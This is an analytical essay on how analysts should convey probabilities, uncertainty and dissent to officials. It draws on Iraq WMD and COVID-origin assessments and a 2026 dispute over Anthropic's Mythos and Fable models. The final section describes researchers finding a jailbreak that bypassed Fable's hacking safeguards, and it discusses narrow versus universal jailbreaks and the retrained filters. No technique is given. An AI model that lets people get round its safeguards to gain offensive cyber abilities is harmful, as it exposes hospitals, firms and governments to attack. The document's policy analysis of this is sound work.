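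| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like confidence levels | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands, like "we assess" | 31.4% | 562% |

For most forecasters, then, using the official American terms barely reduces accuracy, which partly supports Lowenthal. The proposal for four categories looks worse. Nobody tested exactly four, but three reduced accuracy much more than seven did, so broader categories would probably make forecasts less accurate unless analysts used them far more often.

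The best forecasters lost more accuracy from rounding, especially at the ends of the scale. With seven equal bands, rounding worsened superforecasters' scores by 1.8% on average for forecasts near 50%, but by 86% for those below about 14%. ICD 203 avoids much of this loss because its lowest and highest bands are narrow. Friedman also told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to forecast mass killings, that using numbers improved accuracy especially for very rare events.

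The Brier score may even understate what officials lose from rounding when the danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose the true chance is 0.3% and an analyst rounds it to 3%, the middle of the lowest band on the American scale. Rounding adds less than 0.001 to her expected Brier score, but it makes her estimate of expected deaths ten times too high.

This evidence has two limits. Ordinary forecasters gained little or nothing from giving precise probabilities near 0% or 100%, and rounding those forecasts slightly improved the median result. The tournament's forecasts also had an average horizon of only 76 days, so researchers could identify the most accurate people by their results, but nobody has a comparable record on AI-assisted epidemics. A figure of 0.3% from an untested expert may be no more accurate than the words "a remote chance", though it is easier to criticise.

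Stating probabilities as numbers also changes how people behave. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to what critics of false precision feared, those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, particularly among those who were least accurate. These results suggest that numbers pose more danger when analysts produce them than when officials read them. Friedman and colleagues think training might correct the overconfidence.

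Kent thought analysts could not estimate the likelihood of some events. He wanted them to call these events "possible", without a modifier, and to save the word for dangers important enough to plan for. It would suit a danger with low belief and high plausibility, because the analyst has little evidence either way. But "possible" covers every likelihood between impossible and certain, so an official can't use it to decide how much to spend.

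### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Analysts may also leave out ranges because they fear losing an official's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this concern, with 5,780 people in total. In one experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

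On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when the figure stood alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between 4.52 and 4.31 was small enough to be due to chance. The range did not reduce trust in the report's writers, but the sentence reduced it slightly. A second experiment confirmed that the sentence lowered trust in the figure, but not that it lowered trust in the writers. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* advises calling the figure an estimate and giving its range.

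A vague warning may do more harm than a range because readers can't tell how wrong the figure might be. But the unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas estimates of catastrophic misuse can span a factor of 200, and people might well lose trust in a figure that uncertain. They might also fail to notice how uncertain it is, since halving or doubling the width of the unemployment range had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. An analyst with a very wide range should explain in words what the range means for the decision.

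### Wording for rare events

The evidence supports giving officials a number with its range. For catastrophic misuse they also need to know how much of the risk comes from AI, and a comparison with a familiar risk can help them picture a small probability. An assessment based on Righetti's model might read:

> We estimate that the chance of a small group starting an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people is about 15 in 10,000 a year without help from AI (range 2 to 140). With help from AI systems that pass both tests, we estimate that the chance is about 100 in 10,000 a year (range 15 to 1,300). The second estimate equals the yearly chance of a "100-year flood" in a given place. Our confidence in both estimates is low because we know little about how many people would attempt an attack, and because a laboratory trial with current models could make the estimates several times higher or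 lower.

Giving every probability out of 10,000 lets the official see the increase at a glance, which is harder with 1 in 700 and 1 in 100. The passage also gives the period and the smallest epidemic that counts, and it keeps confidence out of the sentences about likelihood.

Analysts should give a separate range for how much AI increases the risk, because the official can't infer this from two overlapping ranges when the same unknowns affect both. Suppose analysts can't tell whether the risk without AI is 2 or 140 in 10,000, but believe that AI multiplies it by about seven in either case. The risk then rises from 2 to about 14, or from 140 to about 980. AI increases the risk in both cases, so the official would be wrong to conclude from the overlap that AI may make no difference.

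Comparisons with familiar risks also need care. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and planners routinely prepare for one, so the comparison shows that a 1% risk is not negligible. But few such floods kill 10,000 people, and an official who thought only of the flood might underestimate the harm. Before adopting such comparisons, an agency should try them on a few officials and ask what they understood, because none of the experiments described above tested them.

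The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* allow such wording, since they tell analysts to use the yardstick and to explain any other probability terms. ICD 203 requires its own terms but does not forbid a number beside them. Analysts who distrust single figures could extend the bottom of either scale with bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. They would not have to claim that 0.3% was exactly right, and an official could still see that one expert's estimate was far below another's.

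## Reporting dissent to decision-makers

From a range, an official learns that estimates differ, but not who disagrees or why. Suppose three analysts each put the chance that criminals will use a new model to shut down a hospital within a year at 8%. A fourth puts it at 0.4%, because in her tests the model could not get past the login system that most hospitals use. An official who sees only the range, or the average of 6.1%, doesn't learn that the estimate depends on whether the model can get past that login system, which a second team could test within a week.

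Agencies may raise dozens of objections to a long assessment, most of them about wording or minor facts. If a report lists them all, a busy official can't easily pick out the one that matters, so analysts have to choose which disagreements to include. US agencies faced that choice over Iraq's weapons in 2002 and over the origin of COVID-19 from 2021.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

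The agencies still disagreed about what the aluminium tubes were for when they wrote *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the U.S. intelligence estimate that Congress received before it voted on war. In the key judgements at the front, "most agencies" held that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and counted its pursuit of the tubes as part of the "compelling evidence" for this. The objections are scattered through the document, which is about 90 pages long.

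| Objection | Where it stood |
|---|---|
| Energy: the tubes are probably not part of a nuclear programme | In brackets, directly after the claim about the tubes |
| State: there is no compelling case that Iraq is pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme | At the end of the key judgements, with a pointer near the start |
| Air Force: Iraq is not developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons | Among the key judgements on drones |
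| State: claims that Iraq sought uranium in Africa are "highly dubious" | In an annex on page 84, about 60 pages after the claim |

President George W. Bush later appointed a commission to find out why the estimate was wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq describes a contradiction that the phrase "most agencies" hid. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme without the aluminium tubes. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other signs, including reports about African uranium. A reader who trusted Energy about the tubes and the CIA about the weakness of everything else would have found no good case that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Yet the agencies seemed close to unanimous, because only the State Department's bureau rejected the conclusion.

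Counting how many agencies took each side also gave too little weight to expertise. Four agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges and two did not, but the two included the Department of Energy, which knew the most about centrifuges. One senior official complained to the commission that the FBI's vote counted as much as Energy's.

Still, an official could not have settled the question just by asking who the experts were. The Army's specialists on conventional weapons wrongly judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA cited them in support of its own view. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. Anyone with access to the declaration could check that fact, and readers needed it more than a count of the agencies on each side.

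### Who saw the objections

At least one objection appeared in the one-page President's Summary that came with the estimate, a highly classified document that National Journal (2006) describes as a place for the most important conclusions. According to the WMD Commission, the State Department's bureau wrote in it that the evidence indicated "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". George Tenet, who then headed the CIA, said in a statement quoted by the New York Times that "alternative views were shared" with the administration.

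The White House treated the dissent mainly as a minority vote. At a White House briefing in July (*Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2003), an official stressed that the State Department's bureau was "one of six agencies". He added that policymakers had to remember how badly the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. That mistake was a fair reason for caution, but it was not evidence of whether the tubes fitted a rocket.

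Few members of Congress read the full estimate. In *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, Brooks Jackson of the fact-checking site FactCheck.org cites a 2004 newspaper report that no more than six senators read past the five-page summary. In a 2007 survey, 22 claimed to have read all of it, a number Jackson suspects is too high. By either count, most of the 100 senators never saw the objection on page 84. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, said that reading the whole document led him to vote against the war. Jackson doubts that reading it would have changed many other votes, since even the State Department's bureau thought Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" towards nuclear weapons.

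The public saw none of the named dissents. A week before the vote, the CIA released an unclassified paper, which the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares with the classified estimate. The public paper replaced references to the dissenting agencies with phrases such as "most analysts assess", left out the list of confidence levels, and removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. For example, "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" became a plain statement that Iraq had done so.

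The two accounts of how this happened differ. The WMD Commission found that the White House had asked for a public paper in May 2002, months before Congress requested the estimate, and that caveats disappeared when officials tried to make the two documents match. The Carnegie Endowment points to changes that are harder to explain this way, such as an added reference to attacks on the US homeland, though it also lists omissions that made the public version less alarming. The Senate's intelligence committee criticised the changes, which the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* calls a systematic alteration of the classified version.

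The objection about uranium also disappeared as agencies wrote new reports. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) says it was missing from a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. In March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the documents describing a deal with Niger were forged.

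### What the inquiries concluded

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. It concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The State Department's bureau had come closest to these findings, though it too had attributed more nuclear activity to Iraq than the group found.

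The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the CIA had sometimes paid too little attention to other agencies' dissent. John McLaughlin, by then acting head of the CIA, accepted that the key judgements needed more qualification. According to Kerr, he argued that anyone who read the estimate "from cover to cover" would find plenty to debate. But a decision-maker with time for only five pages could miss that debate. The WMD Commission made a similar point about one of the caveats. The agencies stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that they knew even less about it than they had before the 1991 war.

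The claim that Iraq had biological weapons was also false, even though no agency recorded an objection to it in the key judgements. The claim about mobile biological weapons factories came almost entirely from one informant, who had made up his story.

### The origin of COVID-19

The agencies handled disagreement more openly when they investigated where COVID-19 came from. The ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, published in August 2021, presented the competing judgements side by side. All the agencies considered both natural infection from an animal and a laboratory accident plausible, but they disagreed about which was more likely. The table shows how their positions changed.

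| Date | Natural origin more likely | Laboratory origin more likely |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies (low confidence) | One agency (moderate confidence) |
| June 2023 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | FBI (moderate confidence), Energy (low confidence) |
| January 2025 | No change announced | CIA joins this side (low confidence) |

The Department of Energy was undecided until early 2023, when new intelligence reportedly changed its view. The news organisation ProPublica notes that the agencies' June 2023 report left out the confidence levels, so readers had to get them from the press. The Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 origins remain a mystery, declassified report shows* (2023) merged the two agencies' levels, giving both the FBI and Energy "low-to-moderate confidence". Its readers could not tell that the FBI had more confidence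 in its judgement than Energy had in its own.

The CIA changed its position without any new intelligence, according to Fortune (2025). Officials in the Biden administration had ordered the review, and President Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, released the result two days after he took office, so someone who distrusted either administration could suspect a political motive. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the agency referred to "the available body of reporting" but did not explain what reasoning had changed. Under the ODNI directive ICD 203, analysts are supposed to make clear how new information or different reasoning led to a new judgement. Such an explanation would have let the public examine the reasoning as well as the timing.

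Readers took very different messages from these assessments. The Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency’s ‘case’ for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis* quotes Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, who thought the 2021 summary could have been shortened to "we don't know". That was nearly true of the agencies as a group, but it left out their shared conclusion that nobody developed the virus as a biological weapon. For an official concerned with deliberate misuse, that conclusion mattered more than the disputed question.

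None of these judgements included a numerical probability, so "more likely" could mean a 51% chance or a 90% chance. Readers could also mistake the CIA's low confidence for a low likelihood.

The agencies were clearer about what could end the disagreement. In an October 2021 report, they said they were unlikely to settle the question without new information or more cooperation from China, according to CBS News. An official could conclude that paying for another review of the same evidence would probably achieve little. She could also see that measures such as safer laboratories and closer monitoring of animal markets might be worthwhile whichever explanation was right.

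### What makes a dissent useful

A dissent should appear beside the judgement it disputes. The Energy Department's bracketed sentence does, but the State Department's objection on page 84 does not. ICD 203 requires agencies to bring significant differences to their readers' attention, but does not specify where to put them. The dissent also has to stay with the judgement when someone shortens the assessment for a minister, a speech or the public, because most readers see only the short version.

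A reported dissent should name the evidence or assumption in dispute. The Department of Energy's sentence in the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq did this only in part. It identified the aluminum tubes but gave no reason to doubt that they were meant for Iraq's nuclear program. "The tubes match the rockets Iraq declared in 1996" would have been no longer than the printed sentence, and would have given readers a claim to check.

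A dissenter should give her own likelihood and level of confidence. The State Department's bureau thought it "far more likely" that the tubes had another purpose, but didn't give a confidence level. Without both, a reader can't tell whether a dissenting agency thinks the main judgement is slightly too high or entirely wrong.

Finally, analysts should state whether the dissent would change the decision. Suppose the main estimate of an added risk is 4% and a dissenting agency's estimate is 1%. If a safeguard is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.5%, both estimates support it, and the disagreement can go in an annex. If the break-even point is 2%, the estimates support different decisions, and the official needs to see the dissent on the first page. Analysts can use this test to choose which of dozens of objections to highlight, but they should keep the others on record because a later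 decision may have a different break-even point.

ICD 203 forbids intelligence analysts to shape their work to favour a policy, and some will object that weighing decisions is not their job. But the official can supply the costs and benefits, and the analysts can then report whether each estimate falls above or below the resulting threshold without recommending anything.

### Pressure on analysts

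All of this depends on analysts being willing to disagree in writing. Neither the WMD Commission nor the Senate committee found evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement about Iraq's weapons. Kerr reports that three Democratic senators on the committee disagreed, arguing that officials had pressured analysts by making confident public statements and repeatedly asking them to revise their work.

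The commission's own evidence suggests that analysts can withhold dissent without being ordered to. An Energy analyst denied that anyone had pressured the department, but admitted that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Managers at the CIA's weapons centre rewarded judgements that fitted the prevailing view. When an analyst there argued after the invasion that the informant on biological weapons had lied, his office director accused him of "making waves". He had to leave the centre, as did a colleague who wanted to publish a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons.

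In a 2004 survey, 17% of the weapons centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% of all CIA analysts.

*Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (Tompkins, 2025) describes three recent disputes in which each side accuses the other of politicising intelligence. Tompkins, who coordinates intelligence for a US energy regulator, takes no position on who is right. One dispute is over the dismissal of the National Intelligence Council's leaders after its Venezuela assessment. The other two are in the table.

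| Dispute in 2025 | The administration's account | The critics' account |
|---|---|---|
| The March assessment that Iran was not trying to build a nuclear weapon | Critics took it out of context, and Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" | The administration changed its position after the president rejected the assessment, which raised fears of political interference |
| A CIA review of the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election | Agency heads at the time had created a "politically charged environment" that led to an unusual process | Nobody interfered with the findings on Russia, and the review was a political move to please the president |

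The dispute over Iran comes partly from confusing capability with intent. A country may be able to build a weapon within weeks and still not be trying to, so both statements could be true. An assessment with separate judgements on the two questions would have been harder to misrepresent.

Tompkins similarly recommends publishing narrow judgements, such as whether Iraq was buying tubes for centrifuges, on their own before combining them into a conclusion. In 2002 this might have exposed the contradiction between the CIA and the Department of Energy. He also suggests printing the evidence for and against every competing explanation, including those that lack credibility but that influential readers believe. This is riskier, because a weak claim may seem more credible when it appears beside a strong one. Requiring analysts to name the evidence for each claim and give its likelihood would at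 least show how little supports the weak one.

Tompkins warns that the mere expectation of bias can damage intelligence, because readers who expect it will dismiss whatever they dislike. Emails that ODNI (2026) declassified show that officials worried about this in 2021 while choosing outside reviewers for the COVID-19 assessment. One official thought a candidate named Clapper was "probably too politically 'hot'". The official may have wanted reviewers whom both parties would trust, but a suspicious reader could take the remark as evidence that officials were managing the result.

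### Protection for dissenters

US intelligence analysts who think someone has distorted their work can go to an analytic ombuds, an official who hears such complaints in confidence. Under ICD 203, the ombuds at ODNI can advise analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. Analysts at other agencies must try their own agency's procedures first, unless they believe those procedures would not keep their names secret.

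This protection is weakest when the pressure comes from senior leaders. The ombuds reports to a deputy in the Director of National Intelligence's organisation, and the directive gives the ombuds no power to reverse a dismissal. Analysts also have to use their rights. Two Army analysts told the WMD Commission that the estimate's main drafter had suppressed their lower figure for Iraq's chemical weapons. The commission rejected the accusation because their organisation had passed up several chances to record a dissent.

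California's SB 53 forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting, with reasonable cause, that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the law is designed for warnings about danger or lawbreaking, and it does not give an employee who puts a risk at 5% the right to have that figure reported alongside the company's estimate of 0.5%.

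A developer could voluntarily give its safety staff the right to have their dissent published. If an employee who reviews test results disagreed with a finding that a model was below a threshold, the company could print the objection in the model's system card, anonymously if the employee preferred. Governments and outside researchers would then know which test to repeat.

### A specimen judgement

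The page below puts these tests into practice. The model, the organisations, the evidence and all the numbers are invented.

> **INVENTED EXAMPLE: Release of Model X and attacks on hospitals**
>
> A developer plans to publish Model X for anyone to download. The government must decide whether to ask for a three-month delay so that hospitals can fix known software flaws. It asks analysts how much the release would increase the chance that, within 12 months, a ransomware gang stops emergency care at ten or more hospitals at once. The analysts all agree that this chance is about 2% without Model X. The delay would cost $20 million and halve the added risk. An attack would cost about $2 billion, so the delay is worthwhile if the release adds more than 2 percentage points.

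| | Main view: national cyber agency and AI testing institute | Dissent: health ministry's security team |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance | 4 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Range | 1 to 10 points | 0.1 to 1.5 points |
| Confidence | Low, because nobody was defending the test network | Moderate, because the tests used copies of real hospital networks, but only two |
| Key assumption | Gangs lack skilled hackers, and Model X can replace them | Hospital staff will stop most intrusions, whether or not the gang uses Model X |
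| Evidence in dispute | Model X completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts | Staff at two hospitals stopped 19 of 20 attempts; the cyber agency thinks both have unusually good security |
| Is the delay worthwhile? | Yes at 4 points, but not at the bottom of the range | No, even at the top of the range |
| What would change this view | It would fall below 2 points if staff at five typical hospitals stopped at least 45 of 50 attempts | It would rise above 2 points if Model X succeeded in at least 15 of those 50 attempts, or if investigators caught a gang using a similar model for a whole attack |

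> **Next step.** The test at five hospitals would take two weeks and could finish before the planned release.

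## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models because it believed that people could get round the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had apparently read the same research report as the government, but thought the evidence showed almost no added danger.

### A restricted release in April

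Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The law firm Wiggin's *Cyber Security* repeats the claim that alarmed people most, that the model could find flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Anthropic held the model back from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 US technology and financial companies, and later to about 40 more software firms, so they could fix their own products before criminals had a similar tool.

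In *AI cyber threats*, a letter to business leaders on 15 April, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) reported that the UK's AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. This was stronger evidence than Anthropic's own description, because AISI had tested the model itself. The ministers added that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. If both figures measure the same thing, capabilities were growing eightfold a year instead of 2.8-fold. But the ministers gave no unit, range or confidence level, so readers could not tell what was doubling or how sure AISI was.

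The ministers also wrote that criminals would target ordinary companies of every size. AISI's tests could not establish this because they measured only capability. Few criminals can have had access to Mythos Preview at the time. However, the ministers' advice didn't depend on the forecast. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get a basic security certificate and sign up for free warnings, and acknowledged that these were the usual measures against traditional attacks. A company would benefit from them even if AISI had overestimated the model.

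A former intelligence official recounts in The Cipher Brief that some outside experts who examined the models did not consider them a wholly novel threat. Other sceptics, mentioned earlier, pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests without causing a catastrophe. These sceptics and the ministers could both have been right. Suppose that progress sped up from one doubling every eight months to one every four. Eight months after the change, a new model would be four times as capable as the old one, which is twice the level expected under the earlier trend but exactly in line with the new one.

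The sceptics' point matters more for deciding whether to restrict a model, because holding one model back gains only a little time if rivals are close behind. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* puts open-source models about six to eight months behind, close to Casper's estimate.

### From release to shutdown in four days

Relations between Anthropic and US security agencies worsened before Anthropic released its next model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organisations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad. Officials approved the list, then learned of about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls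 before the next model's release. Gizmodo notes that the Post's sources were anonymous and that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also executive chairman of Amazon, whose warning set off the dispute.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with automatic filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards.

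Amazon's researchers found one within two days, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

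On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

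Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI services.

### What the bypass was evidence of

Anthropic objected the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that the jailbreak unlocked one specific behaviour. Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It added that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass, and that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

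Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, and that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. Her review is useful outside evidence, although Anthropic chose her.

By the end of June, Anthropic had tested its claim. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also disclosed something it had not mentioned on 12 June, that Fable had once produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The uplift from a jailbroken Fable was therefore close to zero on these tasks.

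Officials were worried instead about public access to Mythos's hacking abilities. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so only the safeguards prevented that access. Axios's sources said that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. On this view, the main concern was that someone who had got past the safeguards once might be able to do so again and reach something worse, so it mattered little that a weaker model could find the same flaws.

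How worried an official should be depends on how often good safeguards also allow minor jailbreaks. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that Fable's safeguards are weak enough for someone to find a universal jailbreak soon. Suppose also that testers would find a minor jailbreak in the first week in 90% of systems that weak.

| Strong systems in which testers would also find a minor jailbreak | Chance that Fable's safeguards are weak, after Amazon's finding |
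|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 10% | 50% |

These figures are invented, but the real disagreement has the same form. Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts agree. If they are right, Amazon's finding should have changed the official's estimate only slightly. She could still have thought 14% was too high for a model this capable, but then she should have objected to the release on 9 June, before Amazon found anything.

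### The Five Eyes statement of 22 June

While both models were offline, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies wrote that AI makes cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated, lowers barriers for attackers, and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

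The statement is unclear about what would happen within months. Later in it, the agencies wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". The Australian Signals Directorate, whose cyber centre's head signed the statement, used that version in its summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). Journalists read the warning differently, as in Regan's CNN report, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*.

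| Source | What "months" refers to |
|---|---|
| ASD | How quickly assumptions about cyber risk go out of date |
| Regan | When models will be able to launch attacks that overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses |
| CyberScoop | When the public will have broad access to advanced hacking abilities |

A hospital that believed Regan's version might expect an overwhelming attack by the end of the year, while one that read ASD's summary would only review its plans more often. CyberScoop's version is the easiest to check, because anyone can test publicly downloadable models. The statement itself would be hard to prove wrong, since the agencies did not define "current industry expectations". OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity ten weeks later, which fits the warning, but nobody can say whether it exceeded those expectations.

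The agencies cited no test, incident or intelligence report. They gave no probabilities or confidence levels, although one signatory heads the NCSC, which used the British yardstick in its 2024 and 2025 assessments. They may have had good evidence. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* reports that US intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's models. But readers can't tell how much of the warning came from such access and how much from published research.

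The statement records no disagreement either. Its signatories described themselves as "united in our call to action", which is agreement about what companies should do, not about how likely a serious attack is. The former official in The Cipher Brief saw the unanimity itself as a message, but agencies that share intelligence do not form their judgments independently.

The statement needs little evidence to justify it as advice. The agencies told companies to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse their response to a break-in. They conceded that these actions "are not new". Treating the statement as support for the US order would be a mistake, because the order is far more burdensome and the agencies did not mention it.

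### The restoration of access

Talks between Anthropic and the government had reached an impasse by 16 June but later resumed. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, even though Anthropic considers the behaviour it targets low-risk. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and the old ones, which had been in place when the government issued the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

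In his public explanation, Lutnick did not say whether officials had concluded that the original danger was small, or that it had been serious and the new filter had removed it. In a post that GovConWire quotes, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government". Fortune (2026) paraphrased this as alignment with US interests, which is a different claim.

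### What each side knew, inferred and published

The table separates the evidence each actor had from the conclusions it drew. The entries for the US government rely heavily on unnamed officials.

| Actor | Evidence it had | What it inferred | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | Criminals would use such models against ordinary companies | AISI's main finding and a doubling time, without a range |
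| Amazon | A jailbreak that its researchers had demonstrated | The jailbreak was a security risk worth reporting | A statement that it does not discuss such advice |
| US government | Amazon's findings, the NSA's view of them, and joint tests of Fable before release | The jailbreak exposed dangerous parts of Mythos | Remarks and short posts, but no technical finding |
| Anthropic | Its own tests and, by the evening of 12 June, Amazon's report | The report was the reason for the order, and the jailbreak added no real danger | Two detailed statements, the second with a comparison of models |
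| Five Eyes agencies | Not public, though US agencies had early access to the models | AI would soon transform cyber attack and defence | A call to action without its evidence |

The NSA's conclusion is the most important missing fact. A White House official said that Amazon's findings had been "run past" the agency and that officials felt they had "proof", according to Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. The government has not explained what those officials thought the findings proved. The NSA might have confirmed only that the jailbreak worked, which Anthropic does not dispute, or it might have found that the same method could unlock much more.

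A possible Chinese connection is also unresolved. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the government acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear how officials came to suspect this or which group they meant. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Both accounts could be true if officials had intelligence they did not want to share. The suspicion would also explain an order about foreign nationals better than the jailbreak does, since Americans can misuse a jailbreak too.

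The two sides also disagree about how the talks went. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. A senior official told Politico that the government had imposed controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government's 90-minute deadline came without details of the threat. Anthropic's side also gave two accounts of the government's position before the launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to the company said the government had not objected to Fable's release, while Anthropic later claimed explicit approval.

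Some observers suspected that an older quarrel had influenced the decision. In February, the Defense Department had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection with the June order. Later court rulings don't settle the matter because they concern only the February measures. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations in August, partly for violating Anthropic's right to free speech, and an appeals court upheld the other in September. Their October 2026 analysis still describes the export controls as "reportedly" imposed.

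### What a shared factual basis would have changed

Officials blamed the outcome on Anthropic's attitude more than on missing facts. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and fixed or paused Fable. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). An administration official wanted developers of future models at or above Mythos's level to go through the government first, so that it could strengthen its own defences before a release. That would give officials more time to examine the evidence, but wouldn't by itself give the company or the public more evidence.

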